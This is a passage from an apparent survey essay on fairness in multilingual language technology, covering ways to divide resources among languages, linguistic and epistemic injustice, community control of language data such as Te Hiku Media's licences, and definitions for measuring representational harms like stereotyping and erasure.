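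Counting languages protects small communities, which would otherwise lose almost every such contest because they are small. But it gives each speaker of B as much weight as 100 speakers of A, which is hard to justify if the purpose of the software is to benefit people. It also depends on where linguists draw the boundaries between languages. If they reclassified B as two languages, its speakers would get twice the weight. Speakers of AAE would gain nothing, because AAE is a variety of English and English already scores well.

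An average for a language can hide other differences between its speakers. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard, in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, compared men and women, and native and non-native speakers, and found that models were not equally fair across languages or groups of users. People may also speak more than one language. If most speakers of B are fluent in A, they already have software that works fairly well, and their real position may be closer to 0.80 than 0.10. Mukhija and colleagues note that some speakers of a minority language would rather use technology in a majority language because it offers better economic opportunities, and say it would be "overreaching" for a technologist to push the minority language on them.

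Maximin gives the same answer whichever unit the company uses, but it has problems of its own. Choudhury and Deshpande re-examined results published in 2020 for several models that researchers have since overtaken. At labelling parts of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 out of 100 and MMTE averaged 72.3. XLM-R scored only 15.9 in its worst language, while MMTE scored 43.1. Few people would think an extra 0.3 on the average justified such a poor result for one language.

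When the task was to find names of people and places in a text, MMTE's lowest score was 3.9 and XLM-R's was 1.3. Under maximin, researchers should again choose MMTE. But this would lower the average score from 65.4 to 58.3 without helping speakers of the worst-served language, because a model that scores 3.9 is useless to them.

Choudhury and Deshpande derive maximin from several conditions, including one they call the "least difference principle". Under this principle, if two models differ in their scores on only two languages, researchers should prefer the one with the smaller gap between those scores, provided the lower score goes up. As they define it, the principle sets no limit on how far the higher score can fall, so it would favour cutting one language's score from 0.95 to 0.60 to raise another's from 0.50 to 0.51.

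They also offer an argument that might appeal to utilitarians. Developers often don't know how important each language will be to their users. To prepare for the worst case, they must assume that all the demand will be for whichever language their model handles worst. The model that does best on that assumption is the one maximin selects. The mathematics is correct, but the assumption is very pessimistic, because a company usually has some idea of who its customers will be.

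Philosophers have had a similar argument about risk. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Someone choosing between the two projects this way, but who also knew the population figures, would have a 99% chance of speaking A and might reasonably choose the project for A. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning to defend utilitarianism. Rawls didn't let the choosers rely on such odds, because the losers would have to live with the result all their lives. His worry is much more persuasive for education or legal rights than for a slightly better spellchecker.

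Another option is to accept gaps that result from the work people have put into a language, but not those that result from luck. A model taught a task in English does better in Dutch than in Japanese because Dutch is more like English, which is luck. Choudhury and Deshpande suggest that the effort or money spent on labelling examples could count as work. But this is also luck for speakers of Javanese, because they didn't decide how much companies and universities would spend on their language.

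Choudhury and Deshpande want researchers to state which principle they are using and to publish rankings based on more than the average. Researchers who use maximin should break ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. All researchers should check unusually low scores before applying any rule. This is essential for maximin, since one badly made test in one language could determine the whole ranking.

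### Access to public life in any language

People who have a fair share of software may still be at a disadvantage when they deal with a court, a bank or an employer. Nee, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Hey Siri, can you hear me now?*, start from *linguistic justice*, which they define as equitable access to social, political and economic life for everyone, whatever languages or varieties they speak or sign.

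Political philosophers also use the term "linguistic justice" in debates about what governments owe to speakers of different languages. The political theorist Shorten compares four accounts of linguistic disadvantage, in which people are disadvantaged if they have too few opportunities to communicate, can't do the things they care about, lack important resources, or lack capabilities. Shorten finds the last account the most promising for policymakers. In *Capabilities and Linguistic Justice*, Brando and Morales-Gálvez also use capabilities to work out which principles of justice individual freedom requires. Linguistic justice can therefore build on Sen's approach, with language as the most important conversion factor. A hospital leaflet, for example, helps only people who can read its language.

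In *Linguistic justice as a framework for designing, developing, and managing natural language processing tools*, Nee and colleagues object to poor performance, harmful stereotypes, and software that isn't available in a user's "language of choice". The word "choice" matters in the example of languages A and B. Bilingual speakers of B seemed to have a weak claim because they could use the software in A, but by this standard they may still have a complaint if B is the language they would choose for talking to a doctor.

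Nee and colleagues are also concerned about *linguistic profiling*, in which people or software infer someone's identity from their language. Employers and lenders do this, as do landlords when they turn away callers who "sound Black". According to *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes*, callers typically assume the refusal is valid, so the discrimination often goes unnoticed.

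Software can do the same without anyone intending it. Suppose a lender removes race from its records but trains a model on recordings of customers' calls. The model may pick up features of speech that correlate with race and recommend worse terms for some callers, and better speech recognition wouldn't prevent this. Deleting the racial category would then falsely reassure the lender. To detect the problem, it would need to compare the terms recommended for callers who speak differently but have similar finances.

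Nee and colleagues recommend nine actions for researchers, developers and business leaders. These include working with different language communities in ways that give them power, having people who know a language variety label the data, and changing power structures to put the needs of people at the margins first. The advice about labelling is the easiest to follow, because a developer can quickly hire annotators who know African American English but can't do much alone to change a company's structure.

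The word "equitable" makes the definition hard to apply. It can't mean equally good software in all of the world's 7,000 or so languages, at least not soon. So a company with a limited budget would still need a rule for deciding whom to serve first, and would face the same choice between counting speakers and counting languages.

In *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective*, Rosa and Flores (2023) argue that people who want minorities to adopt the dominant language and people who want society to accept many languages both treat language as an isolated thing to fix. They say this makes existing power structures seem normal. If a landlord uses callers' speech to identify them as Black and turns them away for being Black, software that understands AAE perfectly will not get them a flat. Nee and colleagues partly answer this objection by calling for changes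 to power structures, but following only their framework's advice about data leaves it unanswered.

### Being understood in one's own terms

People can have access to a service in their own language and still be unable to express what they mean through it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term *epistemic injustice* for wrongs done to people as knowers, meaning people who have knowledge and can share it. She distinguished two main kinds. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, as when a police officer doubts a witness because of her race. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people are at a disadvantage because their society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience. In Fricker's best-known example, women who were sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed had trouble explaining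 to others, and sometimes to themselves, what was wrong.

*Diversity and Language Technology* (Helm, Bella and colleagues, 2023) argues that language technology can cause the second kind. It uses the term *techno-linguistic bias* for a fault in which a system's design makes it less accurate in some languages, so their speakers have to simplify or adapt what they say. The paper distinguishes this from a shortage of data. Adding more text won't help a system represent a distinction that its design can't express.

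For example, Swahili and Japanese each have different words for raw and cooked rice, while English uses one word for both. Several large multilingual dictionaries for computers link the words of each language to a set of about 100,000 English word meanings. A program that uses one of these dictionaries to translate a Swahili word for rice into Japanese has to go through the English meaning "rice", which loses the difference between raw and cooked. The program may then return the wrong Japanese word.

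Translation software made a similar mistake when it translated "This rice is tasty" into Swahili as *Mchele huu ni kitamu*, which means that the raw rice is tasty. It also translated "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence meaning "My elder brother is three years younger than me", because the usual Hungarian words specify whether a brother is older or younger. Helm and colleagues, who reported these mistakes in 2023, say that they are systematic where languages draw different distinctions. Newer models may translate these sentences correctly, especially when the context makes the meaning clear.

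Other design choices affect whole languages, not just certain words. Before training a language model, developers usually split words into common fragments. Experiments published in 2023 found that models trained this way needed more text to reach the same standard in languages that build long words from many parts. Splitting words according to the language's grammar reduced the amount of text needed. Developers who assume the standard method is neutral may blame the language's lack of data for a problem they could reduce by changing the design.

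It is less clear that the rice example involves hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense. The women in Fricker's example had no shared concept to use, whereas Swahili speakers have the concept of cooked rice and can explain it to each other. The concept is missing only from the software. All translation loses something, including translation into English, so not every lost distinction can be unjust.

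The charge is more convincing when people depend on the software and can't correct it. Helm and colleagues note that a speaker in South India may have to choose among 16 words for "cousin", depending on age, gender and the side of the family, and that choosing correctly is basic politeness. A chatbot that can't make these distinctions may only irritate its users. But suppose an asylum seeker tells an official that the police arrested her elder brother, and later mentions a younger brother who escaped. If the software translates both words as "brother", the official may think she has contradicted herself.

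This could also lead to testimonial injustice. Khanna and Li argue that a model that processes Swahili less well than English in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. That stretches Fricker's idea, since a model trained on too little Swahili isn't prejudiced against the speaker. But an official can be prejudiced, and a garbled translation may seem to confirm what the official already thinks about people from the speaker's country. The injustice then lies in how the official and the agency use the translation.

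Khanna and Li also point out that a model trained on isiZulu text with no words for dinosaurs or evolution will be of limited use for discussing science in isiZulu. This model lacks words for ideas that people discuss all over the world, while the one in the rice example lacked a distinction that Swahili speakers make every day. The remedies may differ too. Speakers could agree on new scientific terms and publish texts that use them, but someone would have to redesign the multilingual dictionary to separate raw from cooked rice.

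Helm's group tried to do this with a database that covers words from more than 2,000 languages. It records which meanings languages share and where one language has a word that another lacks. Developers can use it to test translation software on sentences that are likely to be mistranslated. The group wants speakers to help define the problem and not just check the results, because outsiders may not know which distinctions matter.

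Such work is slow, and no database can include every distinction that every community makes. A company might be able to add 100 languages by routing them all through English, or spend the same money on supporting a few of them well. If the company judges its success by the number of languages it supports, it will add the 100. Helm and colleagues warn that this kind of expansion can spread epistemic injustice, and Zaugg (2022) lists tools that damage a community's language, writing system or knowledge among the main challenges for digitally disadvantaged languages. But a rough translation of a flood warning could save someone's life, and people who have no software at all may reasonably prefer it to waiting for something better.

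## Frameworks built on community authority

A company choosing between rough software for 100 languages and good software for a few usually decides without asking the people who speak them. Some critics think this is the main problem with the choice. They ask who has the right to decide before they ask which harms to reduce or how to divide a budget, and they argue that communities should have authority over what outsiders do with their languages. Much of this work is *decolonial*, meaning it aims to undo habits and inequalities of power that colonial rule left.

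### Languages as data

The linguist and computer scientist Steven Bird put the case to NLP researchers in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). He had spent years building tools for recording endangered languages, including a mobile app, and he counts himself among the people he criticises. He says he came to see the problem while living in an Aboriginal community in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, where he took part in the language activities of a school, a ranger programme and an arts centre.

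Bird disputes a theory that many researchers rely on without stating it, in which linguists record a language, engineers turn the recordings into software, and the software helps to keep the language alive. He finds little evidence, after 25 years of such work, that documentation has done much to save any language. It matters more whether parents speak the language to their children, and colonial governments often tried to stop them. More recordings don't repair the damage this did in places like Australia, where children were punished for speaking Aboriginal languages.

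Bird also objects to the field's vocabulary. Researchers call a language "zero-resource" when they work from audio and almost nothing else. In one case he describes, a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but had no use for the linguist's transcriptions or dictionary, or for the speakers, because the scientist wanted a method that would work even if nobody knew anything about the language. Bird replies that there is always at least a word list, and there may well be people to ask. "Gold" data means clean recordings of one person talking, with every hesitation transcribed, though speakers may dislike having their slips preserved and prefer to produce a good example of their language. Calling a language "unwritten" describes it by what it lacks and suggests that it needs text.

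In each case, people who know the language lose their say in what is correct and what is worth recording. Bird would start from what they already want to do, which may have little to do with software. When he asked two friends in Arnhem Land, Stuart Guymala and Ray Nadjamerrek, about their hopes for their language, they talked about passing on knowledge to children. An Australian survey found that most people cared less about becoming fluent than about feeling connected to their language and culture.

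Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, suggests, among other things, working on the languages people use with outsiders, including local varieties of English. A speech recogniser that understood Aboriginal speakers' English at a clinic might help them more than one for a language they speak mainly at home. Bird therefore rejects the idea that all languages sit on one scale from under-resourced to high-resource, with engineers moving each one up.

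Bird's point about evidence is weaker than his point about authority. Researchers have not systematically tested whether technology or his alternative helps languages survive, so technology might help. But even if a recogniser did help, the speakers would still be entitled to decide whether they wanted one, just as patients may refuse a treatment that works. Bird acknowledges that his own position is awkward because he consulted Indigenous advisers but didn't manage to write the paper with an Indigenous co-author.

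In their 2024 position paper, *Language Technologies as If People Mattered*, Nina Markl, Lauren Hall-Lew and Catherine Lai argue that researchers should work with language communities to tackle linguistic and algorithmic injustice. Teams should combine several disciplines with speakers' own experience, and should study the history of both the community and the technology. This approach doesn't require a language to be Indigenous or endangered, so it applies equally to speakers of African American English (AAE), who have no council or tribal authority that could sign an agreement for them.

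### Te Hiku Media

The best-known case of community control is Te Hiku Media, in the far north of New Zealand. The region's tribes founded it in 1991 to revive the Māori language, which the government had suppressed for decades. It ran a radio station, and its elders later gave the chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, a mandate to take the station digital. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) explains that Te Hiku then had to build its own machine learning models because the big technology companies saw no profit in the Māori language.

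According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, the first step was a project called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"), in which Te Hiku and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, made an automatic transcription tool. The station's archive gave them an unusual advantage. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, reports that Te Hiku developed its recogniser from decades of broadcasts and extra clips it requested. In the NZ Herald, Jones credits the result to high standards of language and a "meticulous" dataset built on 30 years of material.

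The recogniser transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%, so people who mix the two languages get more than twice as many errors. Te Hiku has also built a pronunciation app called Rongo. Its technology lets learners read a sentence aloud and get feedback on each letter, and takes about 40 milliseconds to process each second of speech. In 2023, Waatea News reported that Te Hiku and the TalkLink Trust were studying whether they could make a synthetic Māori voice for disabled people who have difficulty speaking.

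Te Hiku stands out for the terms on which it lets others use these tools, which it calls *kaitiakitanga* licences, from a Māori word close in meaning to guardianship. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes the licence for Papa Reo, the service through which other developers can use Te Hiku's speech software. Developers must first sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with the principles of *Māori data sovereignty*, the idea that Māori should govern data about themselves, their language and their culture.

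Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) says Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* allows use only for the benefit of the Māori people. The actual terms are more permissive, offering access to anyone whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. A bank could presumably use the service to transcribe calls from Māori-speaking customers, but it couldn't use the transcripts to train a rival speech recogniser.

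The licences also determine who is guardian of the recordings. Developers who send speech to Papa Reo remain guardians of that speech and can choose whether to let Te Hiku learn from it. Under the terms for Rongo, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of whatever learners share and may use it to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and the revival of the language. Learners give up some individual control to an organisation that acts for a group. Mahelona accepts that nobody can talk about data sovereignty without respecting users' privacy.

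Te Hiku doesn't give its tools away, and a critic might ask why, since it is a charity that wants Māori to flourish. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, by contrast, has released a Catalan speech synthesiser built on open-source software. Te Hiku's own recogniser relies on a free toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, and Mahelona tells other communities to embrace open software. Te Hiku argues in its licence that most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods. If it simply opened everything, it says, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world."

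This answer is good but incomplete. NVIDIA can afford to give away a toolkit because its users often buy NVIDIA's chips. If Te Hiku gave away its recordings, the companies with the most computing power could make the best products from them and sell those back to Māori speakers. But the restrictions also burden students and small charities with no commercial plans, who must ask permission and wait for a reply.

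A more serious weakness is that the licence binds only the people who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective rights. A company that finds Māori speech elsewhere on the web can train on it without dealing with Te Hiku. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* points to the organisation's own evaluation of OpenAI's Whisper, titled "another case study in Colonisation". Mahelona advises other communities to keep their recordings off "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

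Te Hiku is also not fully independent financially. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded it NZ$13 million for Papa Reo, a seven-year project, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. It was the only project of its kind not led by a university. Its larger aim is a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can build their own speech tools. The grant should run out around the end of 2026.

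Articles published in 2026 still give the recogniser's accuracy as 92%, the figure reported in 2024, though journalists may just be repeating it. The radio stations behind such archives have had a difficult year. The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news* reports that the national Māori radio network, which Jones chairs, was considering legal action over a possible loss of government funding. In May the government set aside NZ$48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting (Potaka, 2026, *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori*). Even a community that owns all its recordings may still need the state to pay the people who make them.

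Few communities could copy Te Hiku. Māori are about 17% of New Zealand's population, and their tribes are a considerable political and economic force, partly because of settlements under the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. The treaty upholds Māori authority over their treasures, which by law include the language. A people with 2,000 speakers, no radio archive and no treaty would start from a much weaker position, and would more often have to deal with outsiders who have already decided on a project.

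### From being told to being in charge

Outsiders nearly always say that they involve the community, but this can mean almost anything. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation in planning on a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, *manipulation* and *therapy*, people have no real part, and officials aim to win them over or treat them as the problem. On the middle rungs, *informing*, *consultation* and *placation*, people get a hearing but can't make anyone act on what they say. Citizens begin to gain power at *partnership*, and gain more at *delegated power* and then *citizen control*.

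A company might want to make a dictation tool for schools in a small language. Sending parents a leaflet about the tool would count as informing them, and surveying them about its design would count as consulting them. Giving one teacher a seat on an advisory board of 12 would be placation, since the other 11 members could always outvote the teacher. In a partnership, the company and the parents' association would have to agree before either could go ahead. The company would delegate power if it let the association make the final decision on something like which dialects to include. Under citizen control, the association would own the project and could hire a different company, which is roughly Te Hiku's position.

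A higher rung isn't always better for everyone involved. Parents may not want to run a software project, and some would be happy just to answer a survey. The ladder is most useful for catching a mismatch between what a company claims and what it does. *COACT*, by Petti, Claus and colleagues, cites research that found most participatory AI projects stay on the middle rungs.

### The COACT roadmap

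Petti and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, wrote *COACT* as a roadmap for developers. It combines advice from NLP, human-computer interaction, international development and other fields. Its first principle is to involve the community and other stakeholders throughout and to focus on their needs. It also advises developers to plan for long-term benefits, risks and upkeep, train local people, support existing projects, be open and fair, protect privacy, and keep reflecting on their work and documenting it.

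These principles would commit a developer to little by themselves. The five stages are more specific about who decides what.

| Stage | What developers do | What the community helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Study local needs, power relations and existing tools, and seek approval | Whether to let the team start work |
| Fieldwork | Hold interviews and group discussions | Whether to build anything, what to build, who does what, and who owns the data |
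| Development | Collect and label data, then train and test the system | Which model to use and how to judge its performance |
| Deployment | Run a pilot, then release the tool | How to introduce the tool and what risks it carries |
| Maintenance | Find money, fix faults and update the tool | Whether to take over running it |

The most important decision, whether to build anything at all, comes in the second stage, before anyone has collected training data. Developers and community members make it together after discussing the interview findings. They might vote on which data sources to use. They should then agree, preferably in writing and in whatever language suits the community, on who owns the data and what others may do with it. Harms-based checklists often include the question of whether a system is needed, but developers answer it themselves.

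The later stages are vaguer. Community members "can be involved" in discussions of how to use a model, for instance, and a company could satisfy that with one meeting. "All relevant stakeholders" decide whether to build, and these may include the government, businesses and funders as well as the people who speak the language. Petti and colleagues don't say who has the final say if these groups disagree. Following the roadmap faithfully would bring a developer to partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but consultation might be enough to meet the roadmap's wording.

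One of their examples shows that a project can succeed without going even that far. They praise M-PESA, a service for sending money by phone that now has 51 million customers in Africa, for starting with workshops in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam instead of in an office in England. But they list banks, lenders, charities, regulators and technology suppliers as participants, and no ordinary people who wanted to send money home. The local knowledge that made the product useful came largely from institutions.

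Petti and colleagues also acknowledge that they made the roadmap by reviewing publications in English, without working directly with affected communities. They call it a foundation to test and refine. They wrote it for outsiders going into a community, though they think people could adapt it for use in their own communities.

### Models that cover hundreds of languages

The roadmap suits a team that works with one community for several years. Companies that train a single model on hundreds of languages work differently, and may employ few speakers of most of them. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) address this harder case in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*. Many of them work at Google, which builds such models.

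They argue that developers treat the text they can collect in a language as if it were the whole language. Oshiwambo, spoken in Namibia and Angola, has at least five ways to say goodbye, so a test that accepts only one will mark good answers wrong. About 80% of African languages use tone to distinguish meanings, yet NLP researchers have largely overlooked tone. Speakers could tell developers about both problems before the developers wrote a test.

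Speakers might also say they want something else. Smart and colleagues ask what should happen if a community needs affordable internet access, fonts that show its letters properly and better keyboards more than the latest chatbot. They want companies to share skills and resources so that people can pursue their own plans, and they suggest assessing the effect on a community's human rights before adding its language to a model's training data. They knew of no such assessment for linguistic rights.

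Smart and colleagues' boldest claim is that regions with marginalised languages should have "absolute authority" over how anyone collects, labels and models language data. It is hard to see who would exercise this authority. They themselves note that a colonial border divides Hausa speakers between Nigeria and Niger. No government or other single body represents all of these speakers.

Giving the authority to governments could also defeat the purpose. India, for example, is funding AI in several Indian languages to depend less on foreign companies. Smith and colleagues warn that such "sovereign AI" shifts the hierarchy of languages rather than removing it, because officials must choose which languages to put first and which variety of each is standard. Speakers of a small language may find their own government as hard to influence as a foreign company.

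### Objections to participation

The most common complaint about consultation is that it changes nothing. A company holds a workshop, then builds what it had already planned. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, a discussion of AI and the Hakka language in Taiwan, attributes this to a lack of enforceable decision-making rights. A contract can provide such rights, for example by giving a community a veto over a product's release, or ownership of the recordings if the company breaks its promises. Outsiders can also check what happened afterwards. Bird suggests asking how much of the funding went to Indigenous participants, which products reached the community, and whether people there can maintain them after the project ends. These checks are useful partly because researchers often overstate how much their work benefits a community.

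Communities also disagree among themselves, as Bird, Chang, and Petti and colleagues all accept. Some disagreements can be settled by letting each person choose. If some AAE speakers want a chatbot to reply in AAE and others don't, the company can offer a setting. But recordings of a ceremony can't be made public for some members and kept private for others, so the community needs an accepted way to decide whether to publish them, such as a vote or a council. If it has none, a developer who picks a side is exercising authority that was supposed to belong to the community.

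An outsider needs introductions to a community, and these usually come from leaders, officials or charity staff. Bird warns that researchers can unwittingly align themselves with particular clans and gatekeepers. COACT recommends talking to a varied group of people for this reason, although it also recommends involving religious leaders and elders. Avoiding gatekeepers is seldom realistic, and it would be insulting where people regard them as their rightful representatives. But developers can avoid relying on them alone, for instance by meeting young women without the village's older men in the room. Deaf people have long made a similar complaint about hearing experts who speak for them.

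Participation is also work, and it is often unpaid. Bird describes the transcription that some projects demand as a "monumental and menial workload" for linguists and speakers. In a small community that attracts a lot of research, the same dozen people may attend every meeting. Companies that pay engineers can pay speakers too, but people who depend on a project for their income may hesitate to say that it should stop. Bird mentions grants that go directly to Indigenous organisations, which would make it easier for them to dismiss an outside partner. Developers could also ask for less of people's time by not consulting them on minor design decisions.

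A philosophical objection remains even if a company avoids all these faults. Suppose a local council approves a speech recogniser for its benefits office after a fair and well-attended debate. The recogniser works badly for older women, few of whom came. The council had the right to decide, but the women still have good reason to complain about the design. Conversely, a researcher might compile an accurate, useful and harmless dictionary from a community's private letters without permission. The researcher would still have had no right to make it.

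A community's approval doesn't always make a design right, and how much it settles depends on the question. The choice between two spellings for a keyboard probably has no correct answer apart from what the people who write the language prefer, so their approval more or less decides it. But approval doesn't settle whether an app may reveal patients' illnesses to their relatives, because a majority can't consent on a patient's behalf. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this danger with Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that understands people through their relationships to others. They recommend it to developers, but note that a focus on communal welfare has sometimes restricted individuals' rights.

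Defenders of community authority can accept all this. Their claim is about who should decide, and people can have the right to make a decision even if they get it wrong, as voters do. But accepting it means they still need an account of harm or justice to determine which decisions a community may not make for its members. They also can't promise that community control will produce better software. Chang proposes that it would help developers find and correct culturally important errors, but offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

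### When a community says no

A right to take part in decisions means little without a right to refuse. Smart and colleagues argue that developers should respect communities that don't want to share data or have their language digitised, and they cite research on Indigenous communities that have asked for this. They appeal to the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to maintain, protect and develop one's culture. From this they cautiously infer that Indigenous peoples should be involved in any data collection that affects them. A right to be involved is weaker than a right to refuse, so the right to refuse needs a further argument.

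That argument is strongest when a project depends on something the community has made or kept, such as recordings of its elders. Outsiders have no claim to these, and wanting to train a model doesn't give them one. The argument is also strong when others would use the software on the community, as when the police want a speech recogniser to listen to its calls. People in the community would bear the risks while someone else got the benefit. In both situations, a clear "no" from the community should end the project, even if the developers believe the community is mistaken.

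The case for community authority is weaker when members of the community want the software for themselves. A council might reject speech recognition because it thinks the language belongs in conversation between people, while a man who can't use his hands wants to dictate messages in it. The council can reasonably refuse to hand over the archive. Its right to stop him from recording his own voice and training a recogniser on those recordings is much less clear, because the language is also his.

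A refusal is hard to apply once a model exists, because developers can delete a recording but can't easily remove what a large model has learned from it. They should therefore ask communities before collecting anything, and wait if they get no answer. Communities have fewer options for material that outsiders already hold. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached labels to recordings of their ancestors made on wax cylinders in 1890 and now in the Library of Congress. Such labels tell visitors how the community wants them to treat the material. Kukutai notes that they have no legal force, so they work only on people already willing to respect the community's wishes.

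Developers may ask again after a refusal if the project or the community's circumstances change, but asking every few months until people give in would be a form of pressure. One risk Bird lists for researchers is that a community may shut down a cherished project after they have spent years building relationships. He advises them to begin with a small pilot and expand it only as Indigenous participation grows. Researchers who do this have less to lose, and less reason to argue, if the community says no.

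## Defining representational harm well enough to measure it

If a community agrees to a chatbot on condition that it doesn't demean anyone, the company has to decide what counts as demeaning before it can test for it. Critics of the harms-based approach complain that its central terms are too vague for such tests. Its defenders can reply that the terms need better definitions, and that these can be written without giving up the word "harm". Some of the critics agree. Su Lin Blodgett and Hanna Wallach, who helped write the 2020 critique of research on bias, have since worked on exact definitions of representational harm and ways to test for it.

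### From a loose idea to a test

Their method comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use to study things they can't observe directly, such as democracy or political ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a version that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Researchers start with a *background concept*, a loose idea that covers all the meanings people attach to it. They narrow this to a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that suits their purpose and specifies what they will look for. They then make a test, such as a set of instructions for annotators, and use it to get measurements.

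Suppose a company wants to know how much of a chatbot's output demeans people. It might decide to look at women, people over 40 and disabled people. Defining demeaning text as text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" doesn't fully specify which text counts, so the company lists wordings that researchers have identified as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. It also decides how to combine them, for example by adding up how often each one appears. Finally, it has to choose who does the counting. Linguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups can draw on their own experience, and crowdworkers cost less.

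The company has no agreed right answers to check its results against, so it has to look for other evidence that the test is *valid*, meaning that it measures what people think it measures. For instance, a colleague who reads the list of wordings might notice that it contains no slurs.

Even adding up the counts involves a judgement, since two mild insults would score higher than one call for violence. People without technical training can spot this in a written definition and object to it, but would struggle to find it in a program. Wallach and colleagues therefore want to separate the definition from the test, so that members of marginalised communities can join the argument about what to measure.

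Researchers often go straight from a loose idea of representational harm to a test for it. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 paper by Blodgett, Wallach and three others, critiques four such tests, the stereotyping benchmarks StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. All four use contrasting sentences. In an invented example, a model might treat "Women can't park" as more probable than "Men can't park". A model that regularly favours the stereotype gets a worse score.

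The benchmarks' designers often hadn't made clear what they meant by a stereotype. Some items were true statements. Others contrasted groups that don't form a sensible pair, or changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which difference had affected the model's output. An average over such items is precise, but it is unclear what it measures. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes a seminar in which students learn to find this kind of problem by reading a critique of a concept and applying it to three recent papers.

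### What a sentence does and what happens next

Researchers also use "harm" sometimes for what a system outputs and sometimes for what that output does to people. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate the two with a theory that the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in 1962. Austin observed that people do things by speaking. Someone at dinner who says "Can you pass the salt?" has made a request, even if nobody responds. Austin called the request an *illocutionary act*. If a neighbour then passes the salt, that is a *perlocutionary effect*, a consequence of the words.

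Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts. The representational harm is an effect of these acts, namely that they entrench a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some people more power, status or opportunity than others. They define the three acts like this:

- *Stereotyping* treats the members of a group as alike and different from other people, and makes some trait a sign of belonging. "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that a masculine gay man is less authentically gay. Flattering generalisations count too.
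- *Demeaning* sets a group apart in a way that disempowers it, but doesn't make any trait a sign of belonging. The example is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
- *Erasing* makes a hierarchy look simpler than it is, or the people in it more alike, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing".

Each heading includes more specific patterns with sample sentences, which would help annotators with less obvious cases. For example, calling a group "so brave in the face of so much adversity" counts as demeaning because it reduces people to one admirable trait.

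Separating acts from effects clears up some confusion. An earlier list of representational harms included both stereotyping and a loss of people's ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues point out that the loss is an effect, so researchers can't measure it from a system's output alone. They would have to study how people behave over time. For example, engineers can count how often a moderation filter flags harmless posts in African American English (AAE), but researchers would have to track the people who wrote those posts to learn whether they have stopped posting.

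However, Corvi and colleagues blur their own distinction by saying that a system entrenches a hierarchy as soon as it generates the output. An output is separate from its effects, just as asking for the salt is separate from getting it. If a chatbot produces an insult during an internal test and an engineer deletes it, it is hard to see what the insult has entrenched. It would be safer to treat such outputs as a warning of harm and to look for the harm itself among readers.

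The definitions also depend heavily on the word "harmful" in "harmful social hierarchy". One sample sentence for erasing is that a group "shouldn't get special treatment". This dismisses a genuine need when said of wheelchair users who have asked for a ramp, but it is a demand for fairness when said of donors' children applying to a university. An annotator can tell these apart only by knowing which group is being treated unjustly. Corvi and colleagues say that in a just world, factors such as race, gender and disability would be irrelevant to who gets power and opportunities. That is plausible, but it is a claim about justice, and speech act theory does nothing to support it.

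### The six components of erasure

Erasure is the hardest of the three to define because it often consists of something missing, and every text leaves out almost everything. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2022) matched 43 existing measures of bias to the harms they capture, and defined erasure as a "lack of adequate representation" of a group's members. Anyone using this definition would first have to work out what counts as adequate.

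*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six components that anyone measuring erasure has to specify. Together, they define an output as erasing something if it makes that thing less prominent than a better output would. Both outputs must reflect the information the system was given or should know, and the second counts as better because it does less to repeat a pattern that ought to stop.

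Their main example is a program that summarises news. Given an article about a police shooting, it writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting".

| Component | What the practitioner specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the output may erase | The officers' role in the man's death |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The summary |
| Base knowledge | Information the output should reflect | The news article |
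| Background conditions | Patterns that ought not to continue | News media playing down police violence |
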